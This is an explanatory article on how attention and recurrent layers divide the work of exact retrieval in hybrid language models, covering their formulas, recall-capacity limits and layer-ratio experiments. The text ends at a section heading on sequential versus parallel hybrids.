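# Division of labour between attention layers and recurrent layers in hybrid language models

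## What is a hybrid model, and what is claimed about its layers?

A hybrid language model is a neural network that predicts text using both attention layers and recurrent layers. Attention layers keep an entry for every earlier piece of the text and compare the current piece with each of them. Recurrent layers process the text in order and compress it into a memory of fixed size. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, use attention in every layer. Hybrids replace most of those attention layers because attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts, but keep some because purely recurrent models tend to recall exact details poorly.

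Hybrid models are often said to divide labour between their layers, with the attention layers fetching exact items from far back in the text and the recurrent layers blending neighbouring words. This description combines at least four claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Separating them requires knowing what each kind of layer computes.

### Tokens, layers and the two phases of a run

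A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, later layers can use the results of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

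Most designs build a layer from two parts, a token mixer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *Griffin* (De, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a hybrid from Google DeepMind, calls them the temporal-mixing block and the MLP block. Only the token mixer moves information between positions; the MLP works on one token's vector at a time. Attention and recurrence are both token mixers, so the dispute over the division of labour is about the mixers. An MLP may still help with recall, for instance by reshaping a vector into something the next mixer can match.

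A language model runs in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt and can handle many tokens in parallel. During generation it produces the answer one token at a time, which is much slower. Google DeepMind's report *RecurrentGemma* (2024), on open models that use the Griffin design, gives roughly 40,000 tokens per second for prompt processing with the 2-billion-parameter model and about 6,000 for sampling.

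The two layer types also pass different information from prefill to generation. An attention layer keeps an entry for each prompt token, while a recurrent layer needs only its final state (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *LinearKV*), from which individual tokens cannot be picked out.

### What an attention layer computes

For each token $i$, an attention layer derives three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output at the current token $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

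$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j)}$$

The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ scores how well the query matches a stored key, and implementations usually divide this score by a constant. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Because the exponential exaggerates differences between scores, one good match can receive almost all the weight, in which case the layer returns that token's value nearly unchanged. A layer normally runs several of these lookups in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

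The stored keys and values form the KV cache, which grows with every token. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a survey of recurrent and hybrid designs, cites a cache of 9 gigabytes for the hybrid Jamba-1.5 at a context of 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 gigabytes for a comparable transformer with 70 billion parameters.

Full attention lets a token attend to all earlier tokens, while sliding-window attention lets it attend only to a fixed number of recent ones, which limits the size of the cache. RecurrentGemma's window is 2,048 tokens, so a fact 5,000 tokens back can reach the current token only through recurrent layers or through several windowed layers that each carry it part of the way.

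### What a recurrent layer computes

Mamba-2 is the recurrent layer in several of the hybrids that researchers have taken apart. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced it as a state-space model, a family with roots in control theory. Its state is a matrix $S$. In the notation of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, the update and the read-out are

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

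At each token the layer first shrinks the whole state by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, which it computes from the input. It then adds the product $v_t k_t^{\top}$, which files the new value under the new key. To read, it multiplies the state by the query. (Dao and Gu write $B$, $x$ and $C$ where the formula above has key, value and query.) Unrolling the recurrence shows how near this is to attention:

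$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\left(\prod_{r=i+1}^{t}\alpha_r\right)(k_i\cdot q_t)\,v_i$$

The recurrent layer's output is also a weighted sum of earlier values, with weights that depend on how well each key matches the query. But the layer does not apply a softmax, so one strong match cannot outweigh many weak ones. The weights on older entries also shrink over time. The layer stores all its key-value pairs in one matrix of fixed size, so keys begin to overlap once there are more pairs than the matrix has room for.

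Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Yang and colleagues proposed, changes the writing step:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. The layer first shrinks the state, as Mamba-2 does. It then looks up the value stored under the current key and replaces a fraction $\beta_t$ of it with the same fraction of the new value. An $\alpha_t$ near 0 erases the old state, while an $\alpha_t$ near 1 preserves everything except the entry under the current key.

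A small example with three tokens shows the difference. Each token has a person's name as its key and a room number as its value. The first is Ann 5, the second is Bob 2, and the third is Ann 7, because Ann has moved. The two names have perpendicular keys, so the recurrent state reduces to two numbers, one for Ann and one for Bob. We use $\alpha=0.9$ throughout and $\beta=1$ to keep the figures round. For attention, we assume a matching key scores 6 and a non-matching key scores 0. For the recurrent layers, a match counts as 1.

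| Step | Attention: cache | Mamba-2: state (Ann, Bob) | Gated DeltaNet: state (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1: Ann, 5 | Ann 5 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Token 2: Bob, 2 | Ann 5; Bob 2 | (4.5, 2) | (4.5, 2) |
| Token 3: Ann, 7 | Ann 5; Bob 2; Ann 7 | (11.05, 1.8) | (7, 1.8) |
| Result of a query for Bob | about 2.02 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Result of a query for Ann | about 6 | 11.05 | 7 |

For Bob, attention comes very close to the right number, and both recurrent layers return a scaled-down version of it. For Ann, Mamba-2 adds her new room number to what remains of the old one ($0.9\times 4.5+7$), which gives a number that was never her room. Gated DeltaNet overwrites the old entry. Attention averages the two entries, which also gives a wrong answer, but both are still in the cache, and a query that also uses position can separate them. Real models give attention this kind of position information.

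So a recurrent layer is a memory that can be searched with a query. Its formula doesn't restrict it to neighbouring words or prevent it from doing retrieval, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained hybrid uses it that way. The example is also simplified. In real text "Ann" and "5" are separate tokens, and some layer has to combine them at one position before a layer can store one under the other. Recurrent blocks usually contain a short convolution suited to this, which blends each token with the few just before it and spans four tokens in Griffin.

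Griffin and RecurrentGemma have a simpler recurrence, the RG-LRU. Its state is a vector $h$, and every entry follows its own update:

$$h_t=\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;i_t\,x_t+a_t\,h_{t-1}$$

Each symbol here is a single number for one entry of the vector. $a_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, and $i_t$ filters the input $x_t$. The update has no keys. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) points out that a query therefore cannot address such a state the way it can address a Mamba-2 matrix. A finding about recurrent layers in RecurrentGemma may therefore not carry over to Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet hybrids, or vice versa.

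### How hybrids arrange their layers

A sequential hybrid alternates attention layers with recurrent layers. A parallel hybrid runs attention and recurrence side by side within each layer and merges their outputs. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) lists Zamba2 as sequential and Hymba and Falcon-H1 as parallel. In a parallel hybrid, the "attention layers" of the popular statement are attention branches, and an experimenter has to disable them in every layer to switch off attention.

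The table gives the layouts of models that appear repeatedly in the experimental literature. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) describes the layouts of RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Liu and colleagues describe those of Granite, OLMo and Qwen3.6, and Kale and colleagues describe that of Nemotron-H. The figures for Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 come from *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026).

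| Model | Arrangement | Layers | Attention | Recurrent | Recurrent type | Reach of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | sequential | 26 | 8 | 18 | RG-LRU | 2,048 tokens |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | sequential | 38 | 12 | 26 | RG-LRU | 2,048 tokens |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | sequential | 32 | 4 | 28 | Mamba | full |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | sequential | 24 | 6 | 18 | Gated DeltaNet | full |
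| Qwen3.6-27B | sequential | 64 | 16 | 48 | Gated DeltaNet | full |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | sequential | 32 | 8 | 24 | Gated DeltaNet | full |
| Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | sequential | 40 | 4 | 36 | Mamba-2 | full |
| Nemotron-H-8B | sequential | 52 | 4 | 24 | Mamba-2 | full |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | parallel | 36 | in all 36 | in all 36 | Mamba-2 | full |
| Falcon-H1-3B | parallel | 32 | in all 32 | in all 32 | Mamba-2 | full |

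In the Nemotron-H row, 24 of the 52 layers contain only an MLP, whereas in the other rows a mixer and its MLP count as one layer. Its attention share is therefore better measured against its 28 token mixers than against all 52 layers. Four of the 28 are attention layers, or one in seven, which is a larger share than in Jamba (one in eight) or Granite (one in ten).

The position of the attention layers matters as well as how many there are. RecurrentGemma repeats a pattern of two recurrent layers and one attention layer, then adds two more recurrent layers at the top. Jamba-Mini repeats a block of three Mamba layers, one attention layer and four more Mamba layers, so its last four mixers are all recurrent.

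Hybrids reached large scale early. *Jamba* (2024) came out within weeks of Griffin, and *Jamba-1.5* (2024) followed later that year with a 398-billion-parameter version that uses 94 billion parameters for each token. The commercial case for hybrids is speed and memory. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports accuracy on par with or better than similar-sized transformers at up to three times their inference speed. Qwen3.6-27B and OLMo-Hybrid-7B both date from 2026, as do experiments on Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with 30 billion parameters.

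Interpretability work tends to use smaller models, partly for practical reasons. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) uses models with fewer than one billion parameters so that a single GPU can test each component of each layer in turn, and it presents its results as hypotheses about larger models.

### Four claims inside one sentence

Dao and Gu put forward an early version of the popular statement in 2024, after finding that Mamba-2 models predicted text best when about a tenth of the layers were attention. They hypothesized that the attention layers "act as a retrieval mechanism", so the model doesn't have to compress the whole context into its recurrent state. They described the recurrent layers' job as general sequence-to-sequence mapping, which is much broader than local mixing.

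The following year, Michalak and Abreu made the much stronger claim that retrieval in RecurrentGemma and Jamba depends exclusively on the attention layers, and that these layers specialise primarily in retrieval.

Other designers had expected nearly the reverse. De and colleagues, whose Griffin model has sliding-window attention but no full attention, say that the attention models the recent past accurately while the recurrent layers transmit information across long sequences. Yang and colleagues also say that the windowed attention in their hybrids handles local context, so the recurrent state has less to manage. These descriptions need not conflict with Dao and Gu's, since a short window forces a different division of labour from full attention. But they do show that being a hybrid does not by itself make a model use attention for distant context and recurrence for nearby context.

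The popular statement contains four claims about a trained model. In these claims, "exact retrieval" means returning a specific item from earlier in the prompt, such as the number stored next to a name.

- The necessity claim: the model cannot do exact retrieval without its attention layers.
- The exclusivity claim: the recurrent layers contribute nothing to exact retrieval.
- The specificity claim: the attention layers do little besides retrieval.
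- The local-mixing claim: the recurrent layers mainly combine nearby tokens.

Necessity and exclusivity are the two claims that people most easily confuse. A hybrid might be given a list of monthly sales and then the question "How much did the shop sell in the month after March?" Its recurrent layers work out that the month is April, and an attention layer looks up April in the list. Attention is necessary because the model cannot answer without it. But the retrieval does not depend exclusively on attention, because without what the recurrent layers supply, the attention layer looks up the wrong month or none. In an ablation, researchers switch off a component to see what the model loses. Ablating attention in this model would show retrieval collapsing, but would not reveal what the recurrent layers contribute.

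Exclusivity can also be true when necessity is false. Suppose a hybrid holds a password in both its KV cache and its recurrent state. In normal operation, the attention layers affect the output so strongly that the recurrent copy makes no difference, so exclusivity is true. If someone switches the attention layers off, the model still gives the password by using the recurrent copy, so necessity is false. Michalak and Abreu looked for this kind of backup by repeating the context and the question in the prompt, a technique meant to help recurrent models, and found no recovery.

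The specificity claim can be true even when the local-mixing claim is false. For example, a user might ask for a summary in French at the top of a 50,000-token document. The recurrent layers could carry the instruction to answer in French through to the end, while the attention layers only retrieve names and figures. Attention would then have the specialised role that the popular statement describes, but the recurrent layers would still be doing long-range work that doesn't involve looking up an item.

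The last hypothetical example is a hybrid for computer code whose recurrent layers only blend each token with the three before it. Its attention layers find the values of variables and track which brackets are still open. Local mixing is true of this model, but specificity is false, because without attention the model would lose both the values and the ability to produce code that runs. Exclusivity is also false if the recurrent layers' blending is what ties each variable's name to its value, since the attention layers' lookup then relies on that blending.

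That last possibility depends on what "contribute" means. On a narrow reading, a layer contributes to retrieval only if it performs the lookup itself, by matching a query against stored entries and returning a value. On a broad reading, a layer also contributes if the lookup depends on it, for example because it helps prepare the query or the entries. The exclusivity claim is much easier to defend on the narrow reading, but Michalak and Abreu's wording, that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, suggests the broad one. To test the claim on the broad reading, an experimenter has to change what the recurrent layers supply while leaving attention in place. One way is a transplant, which copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

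## Why do recurrent models struggle with copying and recall?

Much of the evidence for a division of labour comes from comparisons between whole models. In 2023 and 2024 several groups compared purely recurrent models with transformers trained on the same text. The best recurrent models predicted ordinary text about as well as the transformers, but did worse when they had to repeat something from the prompt exactly. The fixed size of the recurrent state explains why they fail on long enough inputs, but they also fail on short lists that need far less room than the state has.

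### The counting argument

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on copying that applies to any model with a fixed-size state. The model reads a string of $L$ tokens followed by a marker, then has to output the same string. The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token.

1. The state occupies some fixed number of bits, $b$, counted over all layers together. It can therefore take at most $2^b$ different values.
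2. Once the model has read the prompt, its output depends on the prompt only through the state. The model also reads its own output as it goes, but that output follows from the state too.
3. If two different strings leave the model in the same state, it gives the same answer to both, and at least one answer is wrong. So the model can copy at most $2^b$ strings correctly.
4. An alphabet of $D$ tokens allows $D^L$ strings of length $L$. If all of them are equally likely, then

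$$P(\text{correct copy})\le\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A recurrent model with an 8-bit state can copy at most 256 different strings, because the state has only 256 possible values. That is 25.6% of the 1,000 three-digit strings and 2.56% of the 10,000 four-digit strings. To copy strings of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ symbols correctly half the time, a model needs at least $L\log_2 D-1$ bits of state, so its memory has to grow in proportion to the length of the string. Extra parameters don't help, because the weights are the same for every prompt.

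A small transformer avoids this limit because its KV cache grows with the prompt. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-block transformer that copies by matching short runs of tokens. The first block gives each position a key that encodes the $n$ tokens before it and a value that encodes the token itself. As the model copies, its query encodes the last $n$ tokens it has written. The second block finds the position whose key matches and returns the token there.

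Suppose the model is copying the string T R M A T Q and has just written the second T. With $n=1$ the lookup is ambiguous, because T occurs twice, once before R and once before Q. With $n=2$ the model looks for "A T", which occurs only once, and continues with Q.

The method can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens repeats, and in a random string the probability of a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$. For 300 random letters and runs of five, that bound is 90,000 divided by about 11.9 million, or less than 1%. The transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. But the transformer stores every token in memory, and by the counting argument any model that copies random strings needs roughly that much memory.

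However, the theorem only limits recurrent models on long inputs. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of a thousand 32-bit numbers has enough bits to store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They also trained recurrent models to test whether the models learn to use those bits.

### What models learn to copy

Transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters each were trained on strings of random letters. For strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent model needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers. For strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only about ten times as many.

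The team then trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. All the models eventually mastered the training lengths. On longer strings, the recurrent models' accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined more gradually. A transformer with the position scheme from the proof stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Its accuracy began to fall when the researchers inserted duplicate runs of five or more tokens, which suggests that it had learned a lookup much like the one in the proof.

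Another experiment varied whether the query came before or after the text. A model that gets the query last must store the whole text, because any part could matter, whereas one that gets it first can look for a match and ignore the rest. Recurrent models trained on texts of up to 30 tokens did poorly on longer texts when the query came last, but handled them perfectly when it came first. A recurrent model can therefore hold one item over a distance, at least in a small task it was trained on.

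The gap also appeared in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting text, but the smallest Pythia was much better than the largest Mamba at copying passages of natural text. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, hurt Mamba more than Pythia, and even the largest Mamba never copied a shuffled string of 300 tokens correctly. The smallest Pythia also found more numbers than the largest Mamba in a phone book with at least 70 entries. The researchers concluded that state-space models should get an attention-like mechanism for retrieving relevant parts of the input, which is close to how modern hybrids are designed.

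### Associative recall and the phone book

Associative recall is the task of returning the value that was paired with a given key earlier in the prompt. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found that differences in this ability account for most of the performance gap between attention models and an earlier generation of efficient models. They pretrained 17 language models on the same data and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. They then singled out tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier pair. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice, "Rice" after a second "Tim" is such a token. They excluded common pairs, which a model might have memorised in training.

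These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters reached a perplexity of 2.41, while Hyena, an attention-free model with 1.4 billion, reached 3.43. This was surprising, because designs like Hyena had already solved the usual laboratory version of associative recall. But that version asked one question per prompt, at a fixed position, with a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues replaced it with multi-query associative recall, in which the model has to answer several questions in one pass:

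| Part of the prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Pairs | A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2 |
| Queries | A, C, F, E, B |
| Correct answers | 4, 6, 1, 2, 3 |

In one experiment, two-layer models were trained on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens with a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention models solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 numbers. The alternatives to attention exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

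The benchmark is still in use, but the models that failed it in 2023, Hyena, H3 and RWKV, are older designs that mix tokens using weights fixed during training. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet compute their gates from the input, so the 2023 results do not automatically apply to them.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared two newer recurrent models, Mamba and Mamba-2, with a transformer. Each had about 8 billion parameters and was trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. In one test, the models were given a phone book of random names and numbers, followed by two worked examples, and had to return one person's number. The transformer was close to 100% correct for phone books up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens.

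More training did not fix Mamba-2's phone-book failure, although it did help on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the team trained Mamba-2 and the transformer again, on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2's MMLU deficit fell from 17 points to 1.4. The wrong phone-book answers often had several correct digits in the correct places, so the models had stored something about each entry. Waleffe and colleagues called this "fuzzy memory". The Mamba models did better when the prompt named the person before showing the phone book, but they still fell behind the transformer, unlike the small recurrent models that Jelassi and colleagues had trained on query-first lookup.

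### How much memory does a short list need?

Suppose a prompt contains eight key-value pairs, and each key and value is one token from a vocabulary of 8,192. Since $8{,}192=2^{13}$, each token carries 13 bits, and storing all 16 tokens takes $16\times13=208$ bits.

Now compare that with one modern recurrent layer. The Gated DeltaNet layers in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen hybrids have 48 heads each, according to Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*. If each head keeps a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, the layer holds

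$$48\times128\times128=786{,}432$$

numbers. At 16 bits per number that is about 12.6 million bits, some 60,000 times what the dictionary needs. The phone book gives a similar result. With the vocabulary of 256,000 that Waleffe and colleagues used, 500 tokens carry at most about 9,000 bits. From the dimensions they list, each of the 56 layers in their Mamba-2 model has a state of about a million numbers. If a model fails on a list this short, it isn't because the state has too few bits.

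A layer cannot use all those bits as a lookup table, though, because it reads the state by multiplying it with a query. *CARVE* (2026) proves that a matrix can exactly store at most as many perpendicular key-value pairs as its smaller dimension. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) likewise puts the limit at one value vector per key dimension. For a 128-by-128 head, that means 128 pairs.

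A language model rarely needs the exact vector, only one close enough to pick the right token. For this easier problem, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a limit of about $p$ associations for a $d$-by-$d$ matrix, where $p\log p=d^2/2$. With $d=128$ and a natural logarithm, $p$ is about 1,160. This limit assumes random vectors and the best possible matrix, and a layer that fills its state in one pass over a text may store far fewer associations.

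Measured capacity falls between these two limits. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), small models with an additive state, similar to Mamba-2's, recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers of state at a vocabulary of 8,192. At that rate, one 128-by-128 head would hold about 512 pairs, although the scaling experiments stopped at a quarter of that state size. Parameter count and the arrangement of heads mattered less than state size. When the researchers gradually increased the number of pairs during training, DeltaNet (Gated DeltaNet without the decay factor) recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs and the additive model recalled 3,018. These counts and the estimated 512 are all well above eight pairs.

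### Interference between stored keys

Capacity can be ample and a lookup can still go wrong, because the pairs share one matrix. Take an additive state without decay, and let all keys have length 1. If the layer queries the state with key $k_j$, it gets

$$S k_j=v_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The first term is the right value, and the sum is interference from the other values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the query. Random keys with 128 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09. If the values point in unrelated directions, seven other pairs together add noise about 0.23 times as long as the right value, which is tolerable. But a recurrent layer may write something at every token, including tokens that don't belong to a pair. A thousand such entries would add noise about 2.8 times as long as the right value.

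Real keys are rarely random, and the amount of leakage depends on their geometry. For instance, two similar names could have similar keys, and looking up one would then also retrieve much of the other's number. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) is about how leakage depends on geometry.

*Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) notes that an additive state becomes more prone to interference as it fills up. Gated DeltaNet's overwriting reduces this interference, but a later write can still disturb an entry if their keys overlap.

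Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found that recurrent models able to recall 32 pairs on their own fell to chance when they had to recall just 4 pairs scattered among distractors in a long text. If the state had simply been too small, the 32 pairs should have been harder. Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to interference combined with sparse supervision, meaning that few tokens in each training text taught the model to recall. A training curriculum based on distance raised accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000 without any change to the architecture, so the model could already represent a solution that ordinary training had not found.

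### What training finds

Boesch and Wee also separated the effect of the recurrence from that of the components around it. With state size held fixed, adding a short convolution raised recall accuracy by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because it joins each key to its value. The choice of update rule had a smaller effect. Earlier differences between Mamba, which has such a convolution, and recurrent layers without one were therefore partly due to the convolution.

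*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports a similar effect for attention. A one-layer attention model could solve multi-query recall only after the researchers added a simple convolution. A one-layer Mamba could also solve it with a well-tuned learning rate. Recurrent models succeeded only within a very narrow range of learning rates, which the search by Arora and colleagues could miss. Some reported failures may therefore be due more to the training settings than to the layer.

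Researchers usually train each model for a fixed number of steps and measure its ability by the share of runs that solve the task, so a run may also look like a failure just because it stopped too early. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) describes runs that stayed at chance on a noisy recall task for a long time and then improved abruptly. Changing how the model read its memory roughly tripled the share of successful runs, to 9 out of 16.

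Better tuning does not always improve recall. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), researchers trained Gated DeltaNet on lists that grew from 2 to 4,096 pairs. Making the learning rate about three times higher or lower did not improve its recall on the long lists. The researchers expected larger heads to help by enlarging the state. With thousands of pairs, the size of the state matters again. Somvanshi and colleagues also conclude in their review that attention is still better at exact retrieval and associative recall.

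Most of these experiments used small models trained specifically for recall. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) looked for the cause of failure in pretrained language models. It tested the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from Waleffe and colleagues and a 7.3-billion-parameter model for code. The prompt gave the name to look up before the phone book, so the model needed to keep only one number and the size of its state should not have mattered much. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Adding a single marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books.

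The marker worked through the gates, which control how strongly a layer writes the current token into its state and how much of the old state it discards to do so. Yarden and colleagues recorded the gate values for the ten digits of the right number in a run with the marker, then copied them into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level with the marker, and the reverse swap removed the benefit. Scaling up the gates at those ten digits made recall nearly perfect. Because the researchers supplied the position of the answer in this last test, it shows that the state can carry the number to the end, but not that the model could find the number unaided.

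The model seems to recognise the right entry too late. Without the marker, a simple classifier could reliably identify tokens from the right entry by their vectors only after nearly 10 layers, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. By then, the number had already passed through some of the early and middle layers that matter most for storing it. With the marker, the information was available after one or two layers.

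This explanation applies to prompts that name the person before listing the entries. When the question comes last, nothing earlier in the prompt indicates which entry will be needed, so the model has to store them all, and interference between them is a problem again.

### From recurrent models to hybrids

Models built only from recurrent layers are bad at exact retrieval, but the recurrent layers of a hybrid may still play a part in it.

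Recurrent models' weakness at recall may come from a small part of the model. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that transformers and recurrent models both rely on a few heads to retrieve information from the prompt. In a pruned transformer, disabling one such head cut the MMLU score from 66% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The corresponding heads in recurrent models spread their weight more smoothly over the text, so they pick out single tokens less sharply. If those few heads account for the gap in recall between the two kinds of model, we can infer little from it about what the other recurrent heads can contribute.

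The layers of a hybrid learn together, so the attention layers could make the recurrent layers either worse or better at recall. The attention layers might take over the lookup so early in training that the recurrent layers never learn it, even to the modest level they reach on their own. Alternatively, an early attention layer might connect the name in the question with the right phone-book entry and pass this on through the residual stream. The next recurrent layers would then receive the signal that came too late in Yarden and colleagues' experiments, and might store the number better than they could in a purely recurrent model. The exclusivity claim would be true only in the first case, although both hybrids contain the same kind of recurrent layer.

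Recall tests on purely recurrent models therefore make the necessity claim plausible, because these models often fail when they have to find and return an item on their own. The tests don't settle the exclusivity claim, and they don't support the local-mixing claim, because a recurrent layer that returns most digits of a number from hundreds of tokens back is carrying information well beyond neighbouring tokens.

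## What changes when attention layers are added, removed or moved before training?

Researchers can study what each layer type contributes to a hybrid by training versions of a model with different mixes of layers on the same text and comparing them. These experiments show that a few attention layers bring much of the benefit and that their position matters, but they are less informative about what any layer computes.

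### How much attention does a hybrid need?

"Jamba: A Hybrid Transformer-Mamba Language Model" (2024) gives an early comparison of pure attention, pure Mamba and mixtures of the two. At 1.3 billion parameters the mixtures performed best, and one attention layer for every three Mamba layers worked no better than one for every seven. The pure Mamba model did well on most tasks but poorly on some that rely on in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). When it had to label film reviews as positive or negative, it often answered in some other form, such as a mark out of ten. The mixed model used the required labels much more consistently.

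The developers then looked for induction heads in the mixed model. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. The developers published a picture of a similar head, which put its weight on the labels of the example reviews when the model was about to label a new review. This fits the idea that attention supplies the lookup, but attention weights only show where a head attends, not whether the answer depends on it. Answering in the wrong format is also a different failure from being unable to recall a specific detail, such as a phone number.

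Waleffe and colleagues found that their hybrids had the lowest loss when attention made up about 8% of all layers, counting MLP-only layers in the total. Their 8-billion-parameter hybrid has 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 MLP layers, so attention makes up one in seven of the layers that mix information across tokens.

Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta (2026) later tested a wider range in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, training models with about 1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. The table gives each model's loss on held-out text and average accuracy on five short benchmarks.

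| Attention to Mamba-2 | Attention layers | Mamba-2 layers | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 only | 0 | 13 | 2.758 | 52.3 |
| 1:12 | 1 | 12 | 2.741 | 53.1 |
| 1:5 | 2 | 11 | 2.735 | 53.3 |
| 1:3 | 3 | 10 | 2.733 | 54.0 |
| 1:1 | 7 | 7 | 2.725 | 54.0 |
| Attention only | 16 | 0 | 2.750 | 52.0 |

These losses correspond to a perplexity of 15.8 for pure Mamba-2 and 15.3 for the even mix. The first attention layer accounts for about half of that improvement. Models with 350 million parameters gave nearly the same curve. The Meta team found the lowest loss at 1:1, whereas Waleffe and colleagues found it at a small share of attention. The Meta team still recommends about 1:5 as a compromise between quality and speed. At a context of 8,000 tokens, the 1:5 model needs 43 mebibytes of cache, compared with 256 for the attention-only model.

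The attention-only model also predicted text worse than the model with a single attention layer. At this size and with this much training, extra attention layers therefore do not replace what the recurrent layers contribute.

A curve like this shows that a model benefits from having attention somewhere, but not which layers do the retrieval. The twelve Mamba-2 layers in the 1:12 model were trained alongside an attention layer, so they may function differently from the thirteen in the pure model, and some of the improvement could come from them.

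Loss is also a poor guide to recall. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, trained 17 recurrent, attention and hybrid models under the same conditions. Across designs, language-modelling performance correlated strongly with commonsense reasoning (0.81) but only moderately with recall (0.54). The ratio with the lowest loss may therefore not give the best recall.

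Bae and colleagues tested recall with a needle test, in which a long text contained a random seven-digit number linked to a city. Their models had trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. The attention-only model failed almost completely on longer texts, probably because of how it encodes position, and pure Mamba-2 struggled to retrieve numbers from far back. Hybrids with a 1:5 ratio still retrieved well at about 12,000 tokens. This supports the claim that recall needs attention layers, at least for Mamba-2 models of this size, but the hybrid also outperformed the attention-only model, so its long-range retrieval depended on having both kinds of layer.

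### Where should the attention layers go?

Bae and colleagues found that models with one attention layer among thirteen performed best when that layer was in the middle of the stack and much worse when it was near the front. Models with more attention layers also performed worse when the first layer was an attention layer. At every ratio tested, this placement gave them a higher loss than a model with only one layer type.

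The attention layers near the front spread their weight almost evenly over all the tokens, so they were hardly looking anything up. The team suspects that this broad averaging conflicts with Mamba's tendency to focus on nearby tokens. Another possible explanation is that an attention layer at the front has nothing suitable to look up, because it receives only single tokens, such as "Ann" and "5" in the room-number example. One in the middle can use what the recurrent layers have already combined. If the second explanation is right, the recurrent layers contribute to retrieval in the broad sense of "contribute". The placement results fit both explanations.

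Lee and colleagues also found that order mattered in the sequential hybrids they trained, which alternate Mamba with sliding-window attention. Putting Mamba first gave better results overall, but putting attention first gave better recall on short texts. The researchers suggest that the window covers nearly all of a short text, so it works almost like full attention, but becomes a bottleneck on a long one.

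### Are sequential and parallel hybrids different?

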